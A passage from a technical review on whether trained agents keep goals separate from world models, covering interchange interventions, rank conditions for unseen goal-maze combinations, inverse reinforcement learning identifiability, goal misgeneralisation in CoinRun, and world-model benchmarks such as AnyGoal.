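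For an agent, the closest equivalent would be to train the map on swaps in some mazes and test it in others. That would test new mazes rather than unseen combinations of familiar goals and mazes, so the researcher would have to hold out combinations instead. For example, they might train the map on swaps that make the ball the goal in maze 2 and the key the goal in maze 1, but never on a swap that makes the ball the goal in maze 1.

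### Using located variables to predict mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence that a located variable can remain useful on unfamiliar inputs in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used DAS to find variables inside Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary prompts, then used those variables to try to predict whether the model would answer altered prompts correctly. They located the variables before looking at the altered prompts, so they could not have tailored the locations to those prompts.

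Their best method, counterfactual simulation, is a series of interchange interventions. The researchers copy the located variable from a new prompt (the source) into familiar prompts that the model answered correctly (the bases), and check whether each output changes as the high-level model predicts. If the outputs usually do, the model has probably computed the variable properly on the new prompt, and its answer to that prompt is more likely to be right. In the maze example, this would mean copying the goal part from an unfamiliar run into several familiar mazes.

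The five tasks were indirect object identification; PriceTag, in which the model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds; RAVEL, in which it gives facts about entities such as cities; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; and UnlearnHP, a test of instruction following. The researchers altered each task in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy. For example, using names from another language reduced accuracy on indirect object identification from 98% to 83%.

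They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table compares counterfactual simulation with the best score based on the model's confidence and with the best classifier trained on internal activity chosen without causal tests.

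| Task and alteration | Counterfactual simulation | Model's confidence | Classifier without causal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| MMLU, added distractor | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| UnlearnHP, rephrased prompt | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.660 |

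Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten altered settings. Its advantage was much smaller on ordinary prompts, and on some tasks another method did better. On unaltered PriceTag prompts it scored 0.907, while a classifier on the last word of the prompt scored 0.955. But that classifier fell to 0.627 when the currency changed. Many internal features predicted success on familiar prompts, but few still did on altered ones, and those were mostly features that had a causal effect on the answer.

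This is fairly good evidence against the view that a high IIA reflects only the map. A map fitted to accidents of the familiar prompts would be unlikely to predict mistakes on altered ones. The maps were also linear, which ruled out the most contrived solutions. However, the alterations mostly changed wording, format or individual values. They did not systematically pair familiar values of two variables in combinations new to the model, so the results provide little direct evidence about an agent with the ball as its goal in maze 1.

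A high IIA did not guarantee good prediction either. Huang and colleagues found that the two generally rose together, but that this no longer held as IIA approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had very high IIA but only weakly predicted correct answers, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. An agent's goal could well be a variable like this. The agent might represent "ball" correctly in every maze and still fail to reach the ball in some of them.

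### Finding the inputs on which a map works

A map may also be right for some inputs and wrong for others. The method of Li and colleagues, which earlier separated English-speaking from Spanish-speaking cities, looks for the inputs on which a map works. It treats each input as a point and joins two points if swaps between them succeed in both directions. It then searches for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. A classifier learns to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

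In one experiment, the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten short statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were joined, so the hypothesis seemed poor overall, but it held on a large group of inputs. In nearly all of these, the question was about one of the first three statements or the last. New inputs selected by a simple rule based on position had an IIA of 90%, and those selected by a classifier that used the model's internal features had an IIA of 98%.

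The method selects inputs for which the swaps succeed, so the high score within the original group is not evidence in itself. The classifier's success on new inputs is better evidence, because the classifier predicts where the map will work before anyone runs those swaps. But the new inputs came from the same distribution as the old ones, so this test also covers only familiar kinds of input.

Another of their experiments shows that a map can work on a subset of inputs for the wrong reason. They trained GPT-2 small to compute (A and B) or C, and looked for the final answer at a point where the network had not yet finished computing it. IIA there was about 78%. In the group of inputs on which the swaps worked, "A and B" was almost always false, so the final answer was almost always the same as C. The swaps could therefore work on that group even if the part of the network being swapped held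 only C. A goal swap has the same weakness if the goal coincides with something simpler on every tested combination.

The eight training inputs form 28 pairs, all of which are joined for a planner. For the original table agent, leaving aside lucky guesses, two inputs are joined only if they share a goal or a maze, because otherwise at least one of the two swaps has an unseen result. That leaves eight pairs, which form a ring, so the largest group in which every pair is joined has two inputs.

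If training had instead covered a complete block, such as the key and the lamp in both maze 1 and maze 4, the result of every swap among those four inputs would have appeared in training, and a lookup table would produce a perfect group of four. The method finds where a map works, but a researcher still needs the training record to judge whether the agent could have memorised those cases.

### What a fixed map can establish

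To fix the map, the researcher has to freeze its weights and also choose the layer, the size of the goal part, the type of map and the random seed without looking at the held-out combinations. Huang and colleagues similarly chose their settings on data from the familiar distribution. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues' charts for hierarchical equality show the best of ten seeds alongside the average. Using the best seed is reasonable for showing that a map exists, but would be too generous for testing whether a particular agent has a separate goal.

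Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, identified which later changes to the map are harmless when a description is divided into blocks that each hold one concept. A researcher can recode the contents of a block in any invertible way, or move numbers to new positions, as long as the record of which numbers belong to which concept is updated to match. Zaghw et al. proved that any other invertible change destroys the separation between concepts in at least one possible case.

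Their counterexample translates easily to mazes. Suppose one bit records whether the goal is the key (0) or the ball (1), and another records whether the agent is in maze 1 (0) or maze 2 (1). If we replace the first bit with one that records whether the two original bits differ, no information is lost, but reading the goal now requires both bits. To set the goal to the key, a researcher would have to copy the maze bit into the first position, which is a different operation in each maze. A researcher who allowed such a change after the test had begun would no longer be testing the same split.

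If the agent passes with the map fixed, the strength of the result depends on the number of distinct combinations, not the number of swaps. Suppose the researcher fits the map using four of the eight unseen combinations and holds out the other four. Choosing one move arbitrarily for each held-out combination would get all four right one time in 256, so a pass makes a memorised list of answers an unlikely explanation.

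Testing on more inputs doesn't rule out a map that has learned to plan. A flexible map could read the object and the maze from the internal state, work out the route, and convert the result into a state that leads to the correct move. It would then succeed on new combinations for the same reason that a planner does, even if the agent had no planner. Natural runs on the held-out combinations show whether the agent has the ability without the map. Another check is to fit the same type of map to a copy of the agent with random weights. If the copy passes on the same held-out combinations, the success probably comes from the map rather than the agent. In the experiment with separate names, the trained model's success is persuasive because the random model fails.

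Testing on held-out combinations also cannot distinguish between two diagrams that make the same predictions for every held-out combination. An agent with separate labels for object and maze and a complete table of sixteen moves would pass every swap in the grid, just as a planner would. A complete table is a less likely explanation if the agent trained on only eight combinations, because it would need some other way to fill in the remaining eight entries.

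A failure is also ambiguous, because the agent may have a good split that the fitted map missed. In the four-by-four example, the seen results provide only eight informative swaps, so a map fitted to them alone could easily be wrong about the rest.

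## When do the seen combinations settle the unseen ones?

Suppose a researcher records how strongly an agent favours going left for each combination of goal and maze. The scores form a table with goals as rows and mazes as columns. Each of the other three moves has its own table, and the agent makes whichever move scores highest. In the four-by-four example, training fills eight cells of each table and leaves eight empty.

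The filled cells of the table imply nothing about the empty ones without an assumption about the form of the table or about the agent. Any numbers could go in the empty cells, because some agent would produce the resulting table, even if that agent is only a lookup table with sixteen entries. If the assumption is strong enough and roughly true, the seen combinations determine the unseen ones, and a researcher needs to test only a few of those as a check.

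### Scores that add

The simplest assumption is that each score is a sum, a(g) + b(e), of one number for the goal and one for the maze. A four-by-four table then has four values of a and four of b, but only seven of these eight numbers are free, because adding 1 to every a and subtracting 1 from every b leaves every score unchanged.

A missing score follows from three others. For the ball in maze 1,

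s(ball, 1) = s(ball, 2) + s(key, 1) − s(key, 2)

because a(key) and b(2) cancel on the right. The agent has seen the ball in maze 2, and the key links maze 2 to maze 1. To check a whole table, draw a point for each goal and each maze, and a line for each seen combination. If the lines connect all the points, the seen cells settle every other cell. Eight points need at least seven lines, and the training pattern has eight, which form a ring. The extra line provides a test of the assumption itself. If the researcher goes round the ring, alternately adding and subtracting the scores, the total has to be zero. Any other total shows that the scores aren't additive, before anyone has looked at an unseen combination.

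Additive scores would be enough on an open floor. If the goal is a target square and the environment is the agent's starting square, the score for stepping right can be the target's horizontal position minus the agent's.

They aren't enough when the layout changes which way each goal lies. Take two mazes in which the key and the ball swap places, with the key on the left in the first and on the right in the second. Let D be the score for left minus the score for right. D has to be positive for the key in the first maze and the ball in the second, and negative for the other two combinations. But if the scores are additive, so is D, and then

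D(key, first) + D(ball, second) = D(ball, first) + D(key, second)

The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative, so no agent with additive scores can fetch both objects in both mazes.

### Scores that multiply

In the swapped mazes, the product D = a(g) × b(e) has the correct sign for all four combinations of goal and maze if a is 1 for the key and −1 for the ball, and b is 1 for the first maze and −1 for the second.

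A table of this form has rank one. The rank of a table is the smallest number of such products that add up to it, so a table of rank two has the form a₁(g)b₁(e) + a₂(g)b₂(e). Every row of a rank-one table is a multiple of the same row, and every row of a rank-two table is a weighted sum of the same two rows.

In a table of rank one, a missing cell again follows from three others, this time by ratios. If the key scores 2 in maze 2 and 6 in maze 1, maze 1 triples the scores, so a ball that scores 3 in maze 2 must score 9 in maze 1. The rule fails if the number it divides by, here the 2, is zero. Like an additive table, a four-by-four table of rank one has seven free numbers. If no seen score is zero, each of the eight unseen cells follows from three seen cells in a single step.

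A rank-two table has twelve free numbers. Each goal and each maze has two numbers, sixteen in total, but four are redundant because the two products can be mixed with each other without changing the table. Eight seen cells cannot fix twelve numbers, so the training pattern is no longer enough to determine the unseen cells.

Four more cells would be enough if they completed the rows for the cup and the lamp, so that the agent had trained on fetching both objects in every maze. The key's row is then a mixture of those two rows, and its two seen scores fix the proportions. The same is true of the ball's row. The method fails for the key or the ball if the cup's and lamp's scores are proportional to each other in the two mazes where the agent trained on that object.

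A planner's table can easily have a rank higher than two. If a move scores 1 when it leads to the goal and 0 otherwise, and a different object is on the left in each maze, the table for going left has rank four. It has sixteen free numbers, so no cell can be worked out from the others.

But the correct move only has to score highest, and scores of lower rank sometimes achieve that. If the four mazes are one maze rotated by quarter turns, the score for a corridor can be the cosine of the angle between the corridor and the object. This score has rank two and is always highest for the correct corridor. The seen cells then determine all the unseen ones, because an object's direction in any maze is its direction in maze 1 plus that maze's rotation. For example, if the key is on the left in maze 1 and straight ahead in maze 2, maze 2 is maze 1 turned a quarter clockwise. A ball that is behind the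 agent in maze 2 must be on the right in maze 1. Eight cells are enough here, although counting free numbers at rank two would suggest they are too few, because assuming the mazes are rotations is much stronger than assuming rank two.

### Which blocks training has to cover

Real scores are noisy and seldom have an exact rank. In *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023) worked out what one can still predict when the test uses pairs of features that training covered separately but not together. They assume that the expected answer is an inner product of two lists of numbers, one for each feature, so the table is still a sum of products, though possibly with infinitely many terms.

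Divide the goals into two groups and the mazes into two groups, which cuts the table into four blocks. Training has to cover three of them: the first goals in the first mazes, the first goals in the second mazes, and the second goals in the first mazes. The remaining block, M₂₂, is the one to predict. If the table has an exact rank and the first block is a square of that size and rank, then

M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁻¹ M₁₂

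With blocks of one cell each, this is the ratio rule: 3 × ½ × 6 = 9.

The first block has to contain every feature that matters in the last one. Suppose the first goals are all small objects, the second goals are large, and only the second mazes have narrow corridors. Small objects fit through every corridor, and the first mazes have room for large ones, so no object gets stuck in the three training blocks. No amount of data from those blocks would help, because the product of "large object" and "narrow corridor" is zero in all of them.

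When the condition holds, fewer than a third of the combinations can be enough to settle the rest. With ten goals, a thousand mazes and a table of rank three, seeing three suitable goals in every maze and all ten goals in three suitable mazes is enough, and this takes 3,021 of the 10,000 combinations. The ring in the four-by-four example has no row that covers all the mazes and no complete two-by-two block, so it can support the rule only at rank one.

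For tables without an exact rank, the guarantee depends on how fast the table's spectrum declines, where the spectrum lists the strengths of the products from strongest to weakest. Earlier results for gaps of this kind required the spectrum to stop or drop sharply at some point. Simchowitz and colleagues allow a gradual decline, in which the strength of the i-th product is at most a constant divided by i^(1+γ). Fitting the two lists in a single stage has a guarantee if γ is above 3 and the fitted lists turn out to be well-conditioned, meaning roughly that none of their directions is too weak. At γ = 3, the limit for the tenth product is one ten-thousandth of the limit for the first. Their two-stage procedure works for any γ above zero.

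They also note that a plain single-stage fit has no worst-case guarantee, because their conditions constrain the correct answers rather than the learned model. The trained agent may therefore get the unseen combinations wrong even if the seen ones determine the right moves everywhere.

Sometimes the network's architecture limits the rank of the agent's own table. If a network computes each score as the inner product of ten numbers from the goal and ten from the maze, its table has rank ten at most, whatever it has learned. Its scores on enough well-placed cells then determine its scores on all the others. A network that mixes goal and maze in every layer has no such limit.

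### Pictures of objects and plans

Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, proved a similar result for images. A network has seen red squares in some images and blue triangles in others, and the question is when it will correctly represent an image containing both. The network has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of slots, one for each object, and a decoder, which turns the slots back into an image. Training has to include every possible state of every object, but not every combination. The proof needs four main conditions:

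1. In the process that really produces the images, each pixel depends locally on at most one object, and the pixels of one object share information.
2. The seen combinations form a convex set, so anything in between two seen combinations is also seen.
3. The decoder draws each slot separately and adds up the results.
4. The encoder reads the right slots from images of new combinations.

The first condition allows the seen combinations to be as sparse as a line on which each state of each object occurs exactly once, and still settle the unseen ones. In an additive table, by contrast, seeing only one cell in each row and column would settle none of the others.

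The other conditions don't guarantee the fourth. A decoder may render every new combination correctly while the encoder infers the wrong slots from the resulting images, because ordinary training doesn't include such images. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recombine slots from training images, decode the result, and penalise the encoder when it fails to recover the recombined slots. Decoding a new combination loosely resembles a goal swap with an unseen result, and encoding one loosely resembles a swap with an unseen input, so an agent could well pass the first kind of swap and fail the second.

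These conditions don't suit a planner. The score for going left depends on both the goal and the maze, which violates the first condition, and the mazes with the key and ball swapped mean the third can't hold. The theory also treats the slots as continuous quantities, but there is nothing between a key and a ball. The theory fits the stage before planning better. If the goal arrives as a written instruction and the maze as an image, each part of the input depends on only the goal or only the maze, and a network might learn to represent any pairing correctly. That would support the variables G and W but leave open whether plan can combine them.

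### New goals and new environments

A researcher can assume that the agent is competent instead of assuming that the scores have a simple form. Richens and colleagues proved that competence at enough multi-step goals requires a world model. Their theorem concerns a single column of the table, which covers one environment and many goals.

The proof recovers the world model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose an action in a given state leads to a particular next state with unknown probability p. The agent must take that action in that state m times, and its goal is for the next state to follow either at most k times or more than k times. It must commit to one of these options with its first move. A competent agent picks the likelier option, so the k at which its choice switches reveals p. With p = 0.35 and m = 20, an optimal agent switches at k = 7, and 7/20 is 0.35.

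Real agents make mistakes, so the recovered probability is approximate. If the agent achieves every goal with up to n sub-goals at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.07. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities fairly accurately even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

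Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem in three ways. It now covers agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below ½, because at ½ an agent could toss a coin every time and reveal nothing. It also needs far fewer goals. One can ask the agent to choose between seeing the result follow r times in a row and seeing it fail to follow s times in a row, which have probabilities pʳ and (1 − p)ˢ. For example, if an optimal agent prefers three successes to one failure, p must be at least about 0.68. With such goals, the error shrinks roughly as log n / n instead of 1/√n.

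The third extension, to environments that the agent observes only partly, is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has, and after the first move the best strategy in the proof is to act at random. Cifuentes points out that an agent whose goals refer only to its observations would not need to know the underlying world.

So success at enough goals in a maze shows that the agent has the information it needs for every other goal there, although it may fail to use it. This conclusion does not extend to agents that are good only at achieving immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the transition probabilities from the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one. The four mazes of the running example come close to this case, since a single choice of corridor decides the result. Mazes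 with several steps and sub-goals would better test whether an agent has a world model.

Richens and colleagues conclude that handling new environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. Suppose a maze contains a light and a siren that always come on together. To reach any goal in that maze, an agent only needs to know how likely each action is to set them both off. It doesn't need to know whether the light triggers the siren or the siren triggers the light. But in a new maze where someone has wired the light to stay on permanently, the siren will sound constantly if the light triggers it, but not if the siren triggers the light. Richens and colleagues combine this kind of example with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which says that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. An unseen combination of a familiar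 goal and a familiar maze does not require this extra knowledge, so a failure there is harder to excuse than a failure in a new maze.

They also warn that some interpretability tests risk circular reasoning. A researcher who edits an agent's world model and uses consistent behaviour as the standard has assumed that the agent has a causal world model. A goal swap carries less of this risk because it leaves the environment unchanged, and natural runs on the same combinations measure the agent's competence separately.

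### One goal in several environments

In each row of the table, the goal stays the same and the environment changes. An agent that goes left towards the key in maze 1 might be seeking the key, or might just favour the left corridor. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function (the numbers it is trying to maximise) from its behaviour, assuming the agent plans well.

One environment is never enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that usually picks the best action but sometimes picks others, with probabilities that depend on how good they are. With 100 squares and four moves there are 400 rewards to find. The agent's choice probabilities supply only 300 independent numbers, because they add up to 1 on each square, so 100 remain free. The rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

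f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, T gives the probability of each next state s′, λ measures how random the agent is, and γ is how much it discounts the future. The function v assigns a number to each state, and any v will do. Behaviour in one environment therefore can't distinguish between a reward now and the prospect of a reward later. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit to more general spaces of states and actions.

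A second environment can remove the ambiguity because T appears in the formula. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour under one set of dynamics will usually produce different behaviour under another. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to an added constant, which never affects behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to check whether two environments are sufficiently different, using the rank of a matrix built from their transition probabilities. In a grid of 100 squares, random slipping levels of 0.2 and 0.4 made the two environments different enough.

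Rolland and colleagues also found exactly when behaviour in two environments determines behaviour in a third, a problem much closer to unseen combinations. It does so when watching the agent in the third would reveal nothing more about its reward. This can happen even when the reward remains ambiguous. If the environment includes something the agent cannot influence, such as wind, no number of environments will identify the reward. In a windy grid world with 400 states, however, they found that behaviour under four wind patterns was enough to train an optimal agent for a new pattern.

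Seen combinations settle much more about the unseen ones when the experimenter chooses the environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. The agent may also value square y, slightly less than x, but its behavior in the original maze doesn't reveal this. With the walls rearranged, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven. If the experimenter can set the dynamics freely, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. When the choice is restricted, a greedy rule that always picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining reward functions works nearly as well as the best possible strategy. In their simulations on ten-by-ten grids,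 where the highest reward was 10, the best method using one environment was still off by more than 5 on at least one square.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) adds guarantees for learning from a limited number of demonstrations. Its method cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then concentrates on those that reveal the most uncertain parts of it. The method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others. After n rounds the error is roughly proportional to 1/n, however many environments are available, although the guaranteed length of the first phase grows with their number.

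All these results assume that the agent plans well for one fixed reward. They can't establish that assumption, which is part of what a goal swap is supposed to test. They do predict what a planner with that reward would do in an unseen environment, and if the agent behaves differently there, that is evidence against the assumption.

### Choosing which cells to test

The greedy rule of Amin and Singh also applies to goal swaps. An unseen cell is informative when explanations that fit the seen cells predict different results for it. The ball in maze 1 is therefore a poor test if it lies in the same direction as in mazes 2 and 3, because an agent that always makes the same move for the ball would also pass.

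The rotated mazes are a poor test for a similar reason. An agent could work out where the ball is in maze 1 from where the key is. It would have a separate goal, but its world model might be a single number, the rotation. Shuffling the objects independently in each maze removes this shortcut.

Even in shuffled mazes, the seen combinations narrow down the unseen ones. In maze 1, the agent has learned that the key is on the left and the lamp is ahead, so the ball and the cup must be to the right and behind, in some order. An agent that reasons by elimination has a one-in-two chance of getting both right. Across four mazes, it would get all eight unseen combinations right one time in 16, compared with one in 65,536 for independent guesses. Adding two empty corridors to each maze would leave twelve possibilities per maze instead of two and lower the chance to one in 20,736.

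The number of cells needed depends on how many free numbers the seen ones leave undetermined. If the researcher has good reason to think the scores have rank one, the eight seen cells fix the whole table, and every unseen cell tests that assumption. At rank two, four well-placed unseen cells are needed to complete the fit, so only the other four test it. At rank four, any sixteen numbers fit, so no cell tests the assumption.

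If no such assumption is defensible, the result on each unseen cell is evidence only about that cell, and the researcher has to generalise by sampling. If the agent passes on all twenty unseen combinations in a random sample from a large grid, the researcher can be 95% confident that it passes on at least 86% of the grid's unseen combinations. A random sample can still miss a rare interaction, like the large object in the narrow corridor, so it makes sense to also test some cells that pair unusual goals with unusual mazes.

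## Do trained agents and world models cope with unseen combinations?

Many trained agents and world models fail on unseen combinations, even in natural runs. A researcher who accepted that an agent has a separate goal only if it succeeds on unseen combinations would therefore reject many existing systems. Some of those rejections would be mistaken, because an agent can keep its goal separate and still fail because its world model or planner is poor. Experiments vary widely in how well they distinguish these failures.

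### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts on the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on.

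CoinRun is close to the diagonal grid, in which each object had its own maze, but it doesn't strictly pair a goal with an environment because the agent receives no goal as an input. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the first over the second.

Langosco and colleagues counted an agent that died or got stuck as a failure of capability, and an agent that reached the end without the coin as a failure of goal. This separates the agent's goal from its skill, but not from its world model. The agent may have detected the coin without having the goal of collecting it, or, as Langosco and colleagues suggest, it may not recognise a coin in an unusual place.

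The success rate alone would have hidden the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it quite often. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels did not seek out the coin but still got it in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

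Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels placed it randomly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect them anywhere. Mazes required more variety. An agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese was placed across quite a large region around it.

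Training sometimes doesn't determine which behavior is correct in a new situation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if someone has decided that the goal was lines rather than yellow things. The prediction for a goal swap, plan(g₂, w(e₁)), can have the same problem because it depends on a description of the goal that the agent's training may not have determined.

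### Predicting which object an agent will pursue

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a much larger scale. They trained agents in random mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many agents then trained on a second object, and some had a decoy in the maze. They tested each of the 298 agents in mazes containing two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never belonged to a goal.

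The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, though nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score to each object using three-quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs.

Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. A feature that belonged only to the first goal usually remained attractive after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they developed little preference for the new feature. For example, an agent that learned to reach a red cross after learning to reach a red object of another shape valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

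Brown and Young also tried to predict the choices from the training history alone, with 57 fitted numbers shared by all the agents. They measured the error by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones:

| Prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Only the last training stage counts | 0.204 |
| All stages count, but not their order | 0.153 |
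| Full model | 0.151 |
| Best possible with a fixed score per object and agent | 0.092 |

The full model's score is nearly four-fifths of the way from the score for equal probabilities to the best possible score. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage, it still did fairly well on agents with two (0.185, against 0.378 for equal probabilities). These results all come from one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history.

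In such an agent, G could be a preference for crosses mixed with a weaker one for red things. That is a goal of a sort, but it isn't "the red cross". A researcher who labelled it that way would mispredict the agent's behaviour in a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, and could blame the split for the error. But the design can't always separate goal from skill. If an agent reached neither object within 200 steps, it may have been pursuing neither or got lost.

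### New combinations of familiar words

Agents that receive their goal as an instruction can do much better. Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025), in *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*, trained agents to walk to one of four groups of objects in a room, following instructions such as "few yellow cubes". Training covered 160 of the 200 possible instructions and stopped when an agent succeeded in 80% of episodes. On the other 40 instructions, the agents succeeded in 76% to 79% of episodes, depending on the order in which training introduced the words.

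Chance was 25%, but an agent that used only part of the instruction would succeed about half the time. This is because one of the wrong groups had the right colour and shape with the wrong quantity word, and another had the right quantity word with a random colour and shape. Judged against this higher baseline, these agents were probably combining the words.

A harder version used prepositions, as in "green capsule on red cube". Agents that started with two or four prepositions and then learned all eight succeeded on about 76% of the held-out instructions. An agent trained on all eight from the start scored 24.8%, but it had not learned the seen instructions either, even after 3.5 million episodes, so its low score doesn't show whether it could handle unseen combinations.

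Each held-out instruction in these experiments is a new goal made of familiar words, and the layout of the room never changes. The result shows that trained agents can recombine the parts of a goal. This is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence about whether they can handle an unseen pairing of a familiar goal with a familiar environment.

Larger systems have more trouble with broader changes. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) tested twelve policies for a humanoid robot on simulated household tasks. The best policy overall, XR-1, succeeded in 80.2% of trials on the tasks it had trained on, 25.2% on new tasks in familiar scenes, and 8.2% on new tasks in new scenes. Appearance can't explain most of the drop to 25.2%, because XR-1 still averaged 55% on the familiar tasks under the strongest changes to lighting, textures, camera and clutter. But the new tasks were not all recombinations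 of old ones, and some may have needed movements that the robot had never learned. The tests also can't distinguish between misreading the instruction, misjudging the scene and failing to carry out the movement.

### How a world model can ignore the action

AnyGoal, a benchmark by Nam and colleagues, tests world models on new combinations of familiar states and actions. Each model predicts what happens next from the current state and a proposed action. A search program, the planner, tries sequences of actions in the model and picks the one that ends closest to a target. The world model never receives the target, so goal, world model and planner are separate by construction, as in the diagram from the first section.

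The goal can still influence the world model through the training data. The recordings come from an expert pursuing one goal, so certain actions nearly always accompany certain states. In the Push-T task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Whenever the expert is far from the block, it moves towards it. A model can then predict the next frame by assuming that the agent will approach the block, whatever action the planner proposes.

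If the expert always takes the action π(z) in state z, and T gives the true next state, the predictor

T̂(z, a) = T(z, π(z))

has no training error at all, although the proposed action a does not appear on the right-hand side. It would be useless for planning, because every sequence of actions would seem to lead to the same future. The four-by-four example has a similar gap. Expert recordings from maze 1 would show the agent going left for the key and ahead for the lamp, but never right, where the ball is.

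Nam and colleagues looked for signs of this in trained models by holding the state fixed, substituting other familiar actions and measuring how much the prediction changed. It changed less where the expert's behaviour was most uniform, for example on the way to the narrow passage between two rooms. They point out that low sensitivity doesn't by itself make a prediction wrong. However, one would expect it from a model that relies partly on the expert's habits.

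### Eight variants of four tasks

AnyGoal has four base tasks and eight variants. In TwoRoom, an agent walks through a gap between rooms; in the variant, it must take a triangular route instead. Push-T has three variants. In Avoid-T, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. Stack-T requires the opposite rotation of the block, and in Anti-goal the agent pushes the block away from the usual target. In the two Insert-Peg variants, the agent must either move around the box without touching the peg or pull the peg out. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube; in the variants, it must either move without the cube or grip the cube by opposite edges.

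The benchmark checks that each factor stays familiar. For every position, angle and type of action, at least 95% of the values in a variant must lie in regions reasonably common in the base recordings, and nearly all must lie within the recorded range. Every variant passed this check. A separate check measures how common the complete combinations of state and action are. Gripping the cube by its edges is a doubtful case, because Nam and colleagues describe it as a new kind of contact.

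All the models were trained on the base tasks only. Five learned from images. Another three received the true positions and angles from the simulator, so errors in interpreting images could not affect them. Every model used the same planner, which searched over sequences of 25 steps, carried out the best one, and could then plan once more. The table gives the percentage of plans that succeeded, with a range for the three true-state models.

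| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** (base) | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 99–100 |
| Route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| **Push-T** (base) | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 89–93 |
| Avoid-T | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 99–100 |
| Stack-T | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 54–71 |
| Anti-goal | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 76–81 |
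| **Insert-Peg** (base) | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 71–74 |
| Avoid-Peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 81–92 |
| Extract-Peg | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17–25 |
| **Cube** (base) | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 21–30 |
| Cube-Hop | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 58–95 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 11–19 |

Nam and colleagues describe the failures as consistent, which fits the four variants that involve handling an object, where success fell in 17 of the 20 cases with image-based models and in all 12 with true-state models. But in the four free-movement variants, success fell in only nine of the 20 cases with image-based models and in none with true-state models.

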